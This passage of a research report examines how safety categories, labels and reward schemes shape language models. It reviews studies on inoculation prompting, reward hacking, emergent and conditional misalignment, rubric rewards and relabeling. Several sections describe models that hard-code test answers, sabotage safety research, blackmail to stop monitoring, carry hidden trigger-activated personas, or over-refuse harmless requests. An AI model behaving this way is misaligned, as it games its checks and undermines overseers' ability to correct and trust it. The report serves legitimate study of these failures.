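| *AILuminate* | Specialized advice | Unacceptable, because it has no disclaimer |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Specialized advice | Unsafe, if a general statement counts as medical advice |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | "Medicine" or "Physical Health" | Unsafe, if it counts as a treatment plan or as unverified advice |
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues | Harmful advice | Unclear, since the name implies harm but the category also includes everything under MLCommons' specialized advice |
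| Mo and colleagues | None | Safe |
| Azure AI Content Safety | None | Safe |

*AILuminate* has annotators check whether a reply gives advice and includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. The label therefore changes if the chatbot adds a sentence telling the user to check with a pharmacist. Annotators with no medical training can apply this rule consistently, which is an advantage, but a reply with the wrong dose passes if it has a disclaimer, and an accurate reply fails without one. If a developer used these labels as a training reward, the chatbot would learn to add the disclaimer but would not be rewarded for asking which other drugs the user takes.

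Even schemes that claim to follow the MLCommons list define the "specialized advice" hazard differently. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, a safety test for Arabic models, gave annotators the wording "harmful or unqualified advice, lacking proper disclaimers", so an annotator could reasonably consider whether the advice was accurate. *Omni-UBench* (2026) has a category for professional guidance without "appropriate qualifications or safeguards", and asking about other drugs might well count as a safeguard. Results for this hazard from two different tests may therefore measure different things.

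A category's place in a hierarchy can also matter. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists unauthorized medical advice under "integrity compromise", beside misinformation and separate from direct physical or psychological harm. A company that reported only the totals for each group would count an overdose caused by bad medical advice as an integrity compromise rather than a physical harm.

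Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter with a "controversial" label, between "safe" and "unsafe", for replies that aren't explicitly harmful but could become risky "depending on context or audience". This is the closest match to the label that the third annotator of the ibuprofen reply wanted, for advice that suits most people and endangers a few. However, it also covers replies that might merely offend someone.

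### Harms without a category

NVIDIA's taxonomy has an "Other" category for unlisted harms, but most lists do not. In the seven-category filter of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, "safe" is the residual category, which the filter assigns when none of the seven scores reaches its threshold. The designers left out elections, disinformation, and attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, so the filter labels these requests "safe" unless they resemble something on the list.

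A case missing from all 17 schemes that Egal and Taskin audited is a child who reveals that someone is hurting them. In their example, a girl asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. They sorted all 174 categories by what each definition describes:

| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
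| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's own situation, or the effect on the user | 15 |
| Too vague to tell, or no published definition | 30 |

Child abuse appears in many of these schemes, but as content the model must not produce or as something a user must not plan. Even KORA, a child-safety benchmark with a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", defines that category by what the model must not normalize or excuse. Of the 15 categories about the user's situation, ten concern harm from the AI system, and none concerns harm by another person.

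Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages in which a child hints at harm and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open, gentle follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. But all six recognized the danger in the message where a child says a friend is being abused and asks how to keep it secret.

They attribute this to the missing category, but their test can't show that it was the cause. The message about the friend was more explicit than the others, which could explain the better replies. The companies may also have trained these chatbots on unpublished categories. None of the six chatbots came from a developer known to have such a category, so the test had no comparison group. Thirty replies to five scripted messages are also too few to estimate how often children get a poor answer.

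Adding the category wouldn't be enough. Most safety filters can only block or flag a message, and a filter that recognized the girl's remark and blocked it would make things worse. Egal and Taskin also warn that children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive filter would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is causing the harm.

A scheme may also include categories that the model never learns from. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) built a Russian and English safety filter that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". They labeled about 35,000 of the unsafe examples with one of 14 harm categories, which they used to balance the data and break down test results. The list of 14 would mislead an auditor about what the filter had learned to distinguish.

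### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A gap in a list of categories may not be the cause of a matching fault in a system. The training data may have contained few such cases, or the developer may have introduced the fault in a later stage of training. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested a label's effect directly, which was possible because hospital records contain several possible labels for every patient.

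The researchers studied a commercial algorithm that helped a large teaching hospital choose patients for a program of extra care for people with complex needs. The program was for the sickest patients, but the algorithm's label was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The hospital automatically considered anyone whose score was in the top 3%. The researchers had scores, bills and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

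The algorithm showed little racial bias in predicting cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the cut-off for the program, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. The gap came from using cost as the label, because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost.

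Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of the label by training three new models on the same patients and the same kinds of input, changing only the outcome each model learned to predict.

| Label the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. Two better-known figures from the study are used to estimate the size of the disparity, not the effect of training on a new label. Under the hospital's existing algorithm, 17.7% of the patients above the cut-off were Black. The share rose to 46.5% in a simulation where the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared.

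Counting chronic conditions is also biased, because a condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor therefore look healthier than they are, so the 26.7% figure may understate how many Black patients needed the program.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers trained a model on a label that combined cost with health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The original label was a number and not a category, but using cost to stand for health is the same kind of choice as using "has a disclaimer" to stand for "safe advice". Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the model predicted cost accurately.

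### When each dataset acts as a category

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, usually combines many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior, such as writing code or correcting a false claim. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also pick up accidental differences between these datasets. The datasets then act as categories that nobody defined, and a model responds to a request according to which dataset the request resembles on the surface.

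Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The error depended more on the wording of the question than on the arithmetic. In a test with another sum, the model wrongly said no all 20 times to "Is 2+5=7?" and also to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so Murray and colleagues couldn't trace this error to a source. To trace errors, they used Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has released everything it used for post-training. They had a language model write ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every answer. For a bad reply, their program identifies the feature that made it bad, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, and counts which features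 are shared by the questions paired with those answers.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary language questions with computer code. A search linked this to formal vocabulary, which appeared in the questions for 831 of its 1,000 matches. For instance, 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data are in a single coding dataset. Formal English was a good clue in this data that a question was a request for code, although nobody had decided that it should be.

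A similar clue, LaTeX formatting, made Tülu 3 worse at mathematics. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appeared in 23% of the questions in one of the model's math datasets, compared with 0.07% in the others. Many answers in that dataset used mathematical software that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX formatting to new problems without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the software 50% more often, invented its output, and got more answers wrong.

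Tracing finds a correlation between training data and behavior, so it could pick out the wrong feature. Murray and colleagues therefore also trained new models on altered versions of the data. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users. Roughly 250 of them reject false claims about inventions, such as the one implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

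The researchers trained new models on data with varying numbers of these false claims and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing the false claims or adding questions about real inventions made the models less likely to reject true claims. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 examples also made them less likely to do so, which means the problem came partly from data unrelated to inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The original data contained examples where the model should disagree, but too few similar questions where it should agree.

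Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appeared in 93% of the training answers to such problems. In another test, the researchers removed the phrase from the data, and the new model never used it.

The study's failure percentages for commercial models show how easily an automated search found failures, and they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would meet one. The search typically generated 360 prompts per round, kept the ones that produced the worst replies, and used their features to write the next round. Each percentage is the share of the final 75 prompts that produced a failure. The table gives 100% for unwarranted refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a version of Grok 4.1, but these models do not refuse every harmless request.

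The figures are also a poor way to rank models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1% for refusals, which could mean that it rarely refuses harmless requests or that the search missed the ones it refuses, since the search prompts were built from features of Tülu 3's data. When the researchers reworded the worst prompts that the search found, the models still failed tens of percent of the time on average in most tests. Adding the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its own Claude apps greatly reduced the failure rate.

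The retraining tests covered only supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 itself, later training on preferences and rewards strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, with no pattern the researchers could predict. Larger versions of the model, up to 405 billion parameters, also had these habits. None of the retrained models was trained on the same examples with different labels, so the tests show how a model comes to rely on a surface clue but don't measure the effect of choosing other categories.

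## Training experiments that change a language model's categories

In 2025 OpenAI ran a comparison closer to the one those audits lacked. It trained one model with the categories it had been using to teach chatbots when to refuse, and another with the categories that replaced them.

### From sorting requests to grading replies

Refusal training sorts requests into safe ones, which the model should answer, and unsafe ones, which it should decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly for "dual-use" requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are common in biology and computer security. The wording of a request is often the only clue to its purpose. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, fully answered a technical question about a material used in fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious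 request for the same information.

The new method, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance and leaves out details that someone could act on to cause harm
- a refusal with redirection, which declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives

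In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how well a reply keeps to OpenAI's safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

A severe violation gets s = 0, and a milder one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal, so declining can still earn a good score. Here are some invented scores for four replies to a dual-use request:

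| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with risky details | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| General explanation without them | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Refusal training has no category for a response that gives only a general explanation, because the model is supposed to decline unsafe requests and answer safe ones in full.

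Multiplying the scores also allows trade-offs that a strict rule would not. The risky answer in the table earns slightly more than the bare refusal. A reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.63, more than the general explanation, which breaks no rule. A violation can still earn some reward unless its safety score is zero, so the rewards depend heavily on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline replies.

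For the matched comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Three to five people compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
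|---|---|---|
| Share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The share of replies with the worst safety rating fell by a third. These reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy and judged harm by their own standards, so the improvement isn't just a result of the model learning to satisfy the policy it was trained on.

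Yuan and colleagues also had a language model grade replies to about 9,000 prompts. By its grades, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety much the same for harmless and malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point, on a scale from 1 to 4, for malicious ones. Much of the gain for malicious requests follows from the scale, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, and safe-completion training rewards exactly these additions.

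The new model did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit behavior. A model that tries to give partial help has more chances to reveal too much than one that declines. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild, because the new model's unsafe replies to malicious requests were less harmful overall. But they reported severity for all malicious requests together, so the figures don't establish this for requests about illicit behavior.

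OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. Human reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found it more helpful in 56% of comparisons, with o3 ahead in 32%. But GPT-5 also had a different architecture, had different training data and was more capable overall, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of safe-completion training.

Even the matched pair can't show how much the categories themselves contributed, because OpenAI changed other things when it went from two kinds of reply to three. It also began grading violations by severity, rewarding indirect help and multiplying two scores. In the policy, it replaced the test of whether a request sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing with a test of whether a reply would make wrongdoing materially easier. To separate the effects of these changes, OpenAI would have to train more models, for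 instance one with three kinds of reply and the old pass-or-fail reward. It would also need several models of each type, since a difference of three percentage points between two models could be partly due to chance in training.

The old categories partly remain under the new policy. The model must still refuse when a user openly states a harmful aim, even if the policy would allow the same information in answer to another request.

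### The same behavior, permitted or forbidden

Other researchers have kept the training replies identical and changed only whether the instructions present them as acceptable. Most of this work concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Training on such a narrow fault can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

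Inoculation prompting tries to keep a model from adopting an unwanted behavior, such as cheating, as its normal way of working. Developers add an instruction asking for that behavior to each training example, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will have learned to cheat only on request.

Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it even solved more problems than before training. It could still learn the format and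 syntax of a good answer from the cheating solutions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the trained model replied in English, often still in capitals. They also used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one of which was insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehavior on all three, but the models still learned the narrow behavior in the data. For insecure code, a placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of faulty code had no such effect.

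Tan and colleagues suggest that a good instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which might reduce how much training changes the model. If a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1%, the log loss is 4.6 and training changes the model strongly. If an instruction to cheat raises that probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.7 and the change is smaller. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found in most of their tests that instructions that made an untrained model misbehave more also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

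Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though. None of Wichers and colleagues' instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still worked. The model probably learned during training to connect the instruction with cheating.

Small changes in the wording of training prompts can also affect what a model learns. In another test, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which a user proposes a correct answer and the model agrees. The model then agreed with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency, but the instruction was much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

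### Teaching the idea through documents

Both of those papers used supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model discovers how to cheat on its own. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the cheating from spreading to these other behaviors more reliably than the other remedies Anthropic tested.

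Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including one scenario where the model could frame a colleague and another where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. When the instructions included an inoculating sentence such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

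The researchers then tried to teach the same idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 AI-written documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debates, and judged its own cheating more favorably than the original model did.

The model that had seen the documents then went through the same reinforcement learning without the added instruction. It became more misaligned than the models that had never seen them, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. Some of this difference existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it behave worse in the blackmail scenario, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out. Putting the instruction back into the training prompts still helped, although one version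 of the instruction became unreliable.

In other cases, documents can affect what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not have. After a model trained on these documents learned to reward hack, it gave more answers to ethical questions that judged actions by their consequences. The researchers conclude that their documents could create a new association but couldn't override the existing one between reward hacking and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of coding tasks, and they accept that more documents, or documents about the specific hacks, might have overridden it.

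Explaining a category to a model may not change how the model learns. Llama could describe reward hacking as acceptable and still learn from its own cheating as though it were unacceptable. Asking a model how it classifies a behavior is therefore a poor way to predict the effects of training on that behavior.

The original effect has also been hard to reproduce in some models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied two families of open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models regularly learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared only in some runs and on some tests. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation brought no measurable benefit there. This is weak evidence against the method, because there was little misalignment to prevent. A reply in the comments on Golechha and colleagues' post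 acknowledges that the low rates and wide error bars make the inoculation results hard to interpret.

### Misbehavior that waits for a cue

A more serious objection is that inoculation may hide misbehavior without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models with prompts that resembled their training prompts. Training on one dataset leads GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when answers have to follow a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave the name in at most 1% of answers.

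When the researchers put the instruction back, the copies in which inoculation had worked gave the name almost every time, which was worse than before. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. But the results varied widely between copies, and a second inoculation instruction worked much better, failing only when the test prompt closely resembled it.

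Models may be less prone to this when they learn from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, it later misbehaved on 11.6% of unrelated questions with the same instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With a similar or opposite instruction, it didn't misbehave at all. But training on its own answers didn't protect Qwen3-32B in this way. These were fine-tuning tests designed to resemble reinforcement learning, so they raise a doubt about Anthropic's result but don't directly contradict it.

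Hidden misbehavior of this kind can also arise without an inoculation instruction. In another test, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The model had treated fish as a category, much as models in the chunky post-training study treated formal English as a cue to write code.

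Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed sentence in the training prompts can become such a cue, whatever it means. If so, some of the apparent benefit of inoculation comes from removing a familiar sentence before the test. They repeated or extended seven earlier experiments. In some, a sentence unrelated to the unwanted behavior also suppressed it. Inoculation instructions often also suppressed behavior that the researchers wanted to keep.

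Riché and Warncke reduced this side effect by writing the instruction in thousands of different ways, so that no single wording became a cue. The wanted behavior then returned, but in most experiments so did much of the unwanted behavior. They used fairly weak models and one training run per condition, and they can't say how much of the inoculation effect is due to cues. Cues probably don't explain all of it, since unrelated instructions and placebos did poorly in both original papers. In Riché and Warncke's version of the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, irrelevant sentences didn't suppress either habit.

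### Rewards built from named criteria

Developers can also change the categories inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model can pick up anything that influenced annotators' choices, including prejudice, and it roughly ranks replies by their Borda count without showing why some won more often. A rubric-based reward model first scores each reply on every criterion in a rubric and then adds up the scores, giving each criterion a weight:

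r = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + βₙφₙ

Here φ is a reply's score on a criterion and β is that criterion's weight. Two replies that score the same on every criterion must get the same reward.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a model from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document describing how they should behave. They worked in four steps:

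1. A language model turned the constitution into 329 criteria. The researchers used 89 of them, mainly those on which replies in their tests actually differed.
2. The model they planned to train scored a pool of candidate replies on each criterion. It also read the constitution and ranked the same replies from best to worst.
3. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total scores matched these rankings as closely as possible.
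4. They changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those replies.

They did this with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

An early criterion the researchers drafted had the problem of merged labels because it measured political balance and couldn't separate a reply that argued both sides well from one that argued neither. They replaced it with two criteria, one for how fully a reply develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. They could then move all three models to the left or right by raising one criterion's weight and lowering the other's, even on topics left out of training.

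Named criteria can also reveal a fault in the rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the weight on sycophancy that best fitted Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward favored sycophantic replies. An ordinary reward model might have learned the same preference without anyone noticing. Gaebler and colleagues changed the weight to a penalty and asked the trained models to rate writing that the user claimed to like or dislike. The stronger the penalty, the less the ratings depended on the user's opinion. This also held for written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

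Two criteria can be named separately and still depend on each other. When the researchers increased the weight on helpfulness, models answered harmful requests more fully. The researchers had chosen test prompts where the more helpful reply was also the less safe one, so a conflict was almost certain. A developer can use the weights to choose a point on that trade-off, but not to determine which point is right.

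### Which biases the criteria let through

Gaebler and colleagues tested whether a rubric limits what a reward model can learn from biased labels by adding controlled amounts of gender bias to preference data. In each example, a model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men. Only the name and pronouns indicated the person's gender. At the start, between 52% and 58% of the preferred recommendations matched the gender stereotype, depending on the model. The researchers then switched a growing share of the other preferences until every preferred recommendation matched the stereotype.

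They trained five ordinary reward models and a rubric-based one on these preferences, used each to choose replies, and fine-tuned language models on the chosen replies. More bias in the preferences led to more stereotyped recommendations with the ordinary reward models, but made little difference with the rubric-based one. The same pattern appeared when the fine-tuned models recommended films, so the ordinary reward models had passed on a bias that extended beyond jobs.

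One possible explanation is that none of the criteria recorded which gender benefited. One criterion measured whether a model would treat an otherwise identical person differently because of gender. A weight on that criterion can discourage unequal treatment, but it can't directly favor recommending nursing to Ashley and plumbing to Michael over the reverse. If both sets of recommendations get the same scores on every criterion, biased labels can't make the reward higher for one than for the other, no matter how many there are. Bias could still enter through another criterion that correlated with the stereotype.

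However, the two kinds of reward model were trained on different data. The ordinary models learned from 400 pairs of replies, all about jobs and all open to tampering. The rubric-based model learned from 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from the other tests. Those rankings could have diluted the bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection came from the criteria alone.

A rubric can also leave out things a developer would want the model to learn. If no criterion covered asking about other drugs, the brisk ibuprofen reply and the careful one could earn the same reward, even if every pharmacist preferred the careful one.

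Behavior that the rubric omits can also change. If no criterion covers overconfidence, and replies that score well for engaging with a user's goals also tend to be overconfident, then giving engagement more weight will select more overconfident replies. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly control omitted behavior, and that it may become a way to earn a high score without doing what the criteria intend. Their experiments barely tested this weakness, because they used the reward only to choose replies from fixed pools. In full reinforcement learning, a model could keep finding new replies that exploit a gap in the rubric.

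### What each comparison isolates

These experiments differ in how much they changed at once, which affects what they can show about the choice of categories.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's matched models | Architecture, pretraining and other post-training data | Kinds of reply, policy, severity grading and reward formula |
| Inoculation in supervised fine-tuning | Training replies | The instruction before each reply |
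| Changing a rubric's weights | Criteria, candidate replies and training procedure | How much selected criteria count |
| Gender-bias test | Candidate replies and fine-tuning procedure | Type of reward model and some of its training data |

OpenAI's comparison most closely resembles how companies build chatbots, but the causes of its result are also the hardest to separate. Inoculation gives the clearest evidence that describing a behavior differently can change what a model learns from it, because the replies stay the same. Even then, the instruction can have an effect through its meaning or as a cue, and researchers need placebo instructions to distinguish the two. In reinforcement learning, the replies differ too, because an instruction that permits cheating affects what the model writes during training.

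Changing a rubric's weights shows that a developer can act on a distinction once the scheme includes it. Researchers could test the choice of categories directly with a small addition to Gaebler and colleagues' setup. They could remove one criterion, refit the remaining weights to the same rankings, choose again from the same candidate replies, and train a new model. They could then check whether the behavior described by the removed criterion had changed, and whether another criterion had taken its place.

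## Revising categories, handling "other" and settling disputed cases in alignment data

A developer who changes a rubric can rescore the stored replies and refit the weights. Changing the categories of a labeled dataset is harder, because annotators have sorted thousands of examples into the old categories and nobody recorded how they would have sorted them into the new ones.

### Renaming old labels or relabeling the cases

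The easy way to update old labels after revising the categories is to rename them using a table of correspondences, like those the UN requires between versions of an official classification. Whether this works depends on how the categories changed.

| Change | What the old label settles | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge "threats" and "harassment" into "abuse" | The new label | Rename |
| Split "harmful" into "rude" and "dangerous" | That at least one of the two applies | Relabel everything under "harmful" |
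| Move the boundary between "safe" and "harmful" | The new label, for clear cases only | Relabel cases near the boundary, on both sides |
| Add a category for medical advice | Very little, since such replies may be under any old label | Relabel "other" and search the rest |

Combining datasets from different developers can involve all four changes. To build GuardZoo from nine safety datasets, Mo and colleagues first matched categories that seemed to mean the same thing, such as "violence and physical harm" in one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. This left 19 categories. They then merged some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. They report that carrying the old labels over to this list introduced mismatches and noise, and some datasets had recorded only "safe" or "unsafe", so they relabeled all 32,460 samples. They don't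 say how often a renamed label would have been wrong, so their decision to relabel rests on an experienced team's judgment rather than a measured error rate.

Three language models from different companies did the first round of relabeling. Mo and colleagues accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the sample was unsafe and on exactly which categories it violated. This settled 20,133 samples, or 62%, and human adjudicators decided the other 12,327.

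This procedure keeps disputed cases in the dataset, which is better than deleting them, but it misses some boundary cases. Suppose that informed people would split 60 to 40 on whether a reply is safe, and that each model's answer varies independently in the same proportions. All three models will agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), including 6.4% of the time on the minority answer. The labels on these replies will look as certain as any others in the dataset. Real models learn from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes, so the share of disputed replies missed could be larger.

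Agreement among the models also doesn't reveal a missing category. GuardZoo has no category for medical advice, so all three models could label the brisk ibuprofen reply "safe", and no person would review it. But a plainly dangerous message goes to the adjudicators if one model lists an extra category. The 12,327 disputed samples therefore mix real boundary cases with clear violations that fit several categories. The final labels don't distinguish the two, but a developer who keeps each model's answers can tell them apart later.

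*SingGuard* (2026), a report on a safety filter from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a compromise for a much larger collection of about 3.1 million samples. For public data that already had labels, the team renamed the labels with a fixed mapping and had a model check each result against the new definitions. If the check failed, models relabeled the sample. The team sent ambiguous samples to several models and kept only those on which the models agreed. The procedure was over 90% accurate at telling safe from unsafe on a human-labeled set, but it removes many of the cases where a new boundary would matter most.

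When Alibaba's team relabeled data from many sources under one scheme for *YuFeng-XGuard*, some samples flipped from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse. The team removed some of these, about 10% of the data, to give the model a more stable target. But the flipped samples were the best available record of how the old and new standards differed. Statisticians lost the same kind of information when they left the death certificates that were hardest to code out of their comparisons of disease classifications.

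The older systems are also a poor guide because a comparability ratio can correct an old total but can't supply the right label for each example, which a model needs. Unlike most agencies, developers have the full text of every case and can have a language model reread all of it cheaply. They should keep the old labels alongside the new ones, since storage costs little and the two sets can't be compared otherwise.

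### Filters that read the policy

Developers can avoid some relabeling by giving a safety filter its categories as input instead of training them into it. An ordinary filter learns P(label | reply), while a policy-conditioned filter learns P(label | reply, policy), where the policy is a list of written rules that the operator supplies with each reply. The operator can then change a category by editing the rule, without retraining the filter.

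The filter has to learn to apply the rules it receives, even when they differ from the usual definition of harm. Both teams therefore trained their filters on the same text with different labels under different rules. In Alibaba's version, a language model wrote rules that added, widened or narrowed a category, and some were written to reverse the original label. The model then judged the text again under the new rule, and another model discarded examples where the judgment didn't follow from the rule.

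Alibaba tested the filter on new rules for an online shop and on changes to the scope of existing categories. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Change to the policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Existing category widened or narrowed | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

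The tests used different material, so the gap between their scores is only suggestive. But moving a boundary is plausibly harder than adding a category, because the filter has to override a definition it learned in training. The 0.75 is also not far above the 0.67 that a filter would score by flagging everything, if half the items in that test broke the revised rules. OpenAI's open safety filter scored 0.67 too. Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, scored 0.95 and 0.77 when it could reason before answering, so a developer may not need a special filter if speed doesn't matter.

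SingGuard checks content against the rules one at a time in its slowest mode. Its accuracy under changed rules was 74%, compared with 65% for a general model of similar design. It may label a harm "safe" if no active rule covers it, so somebody still has to notice that a rule is missing.

These tests measured the filters' labels, not the behavior of a chatbot trained on them. Such training is feasible. Alibaba's Qwen team used its own fixed-category filter, Qwen3Guard, as a feedback signal and reports that it made a model safer without making it less helpful overall. If the filter were policy-conditioned instead, a developer could change the reward by editing a sentence of the policy. But a chatbot already trained on the old reward would need further training before its behavior changed.

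### A double-coding protocol for reward models

Double coding, which statistical agencies use on their counts, could also show a developer what a revision does to a reward model:

1. Draw replies at random from every old category, including "other", and add extra replies on which annotators disagreed. Record how likely each reply was to enter the sample, so that the results can be weighted back to the full dataset.
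2. Randomly assign annotators to three groups. Two groups label the sample under the old scheme, separately, and one labels it under the new scheme.
3. Compare the labels reply by reply, and not only the totals.
4. Train several reward models on each group's labels, changing nothing else except the random starting conditions.
5. Have the reward models score pairs of replies that none of them has seen, and count how often two models rank a pair in opposite orders. Raw scores can differ in scale without affecting which reply wins.
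6. Train the same chatbot with each reward model, and ask people who don't know which is which to compare the answers.

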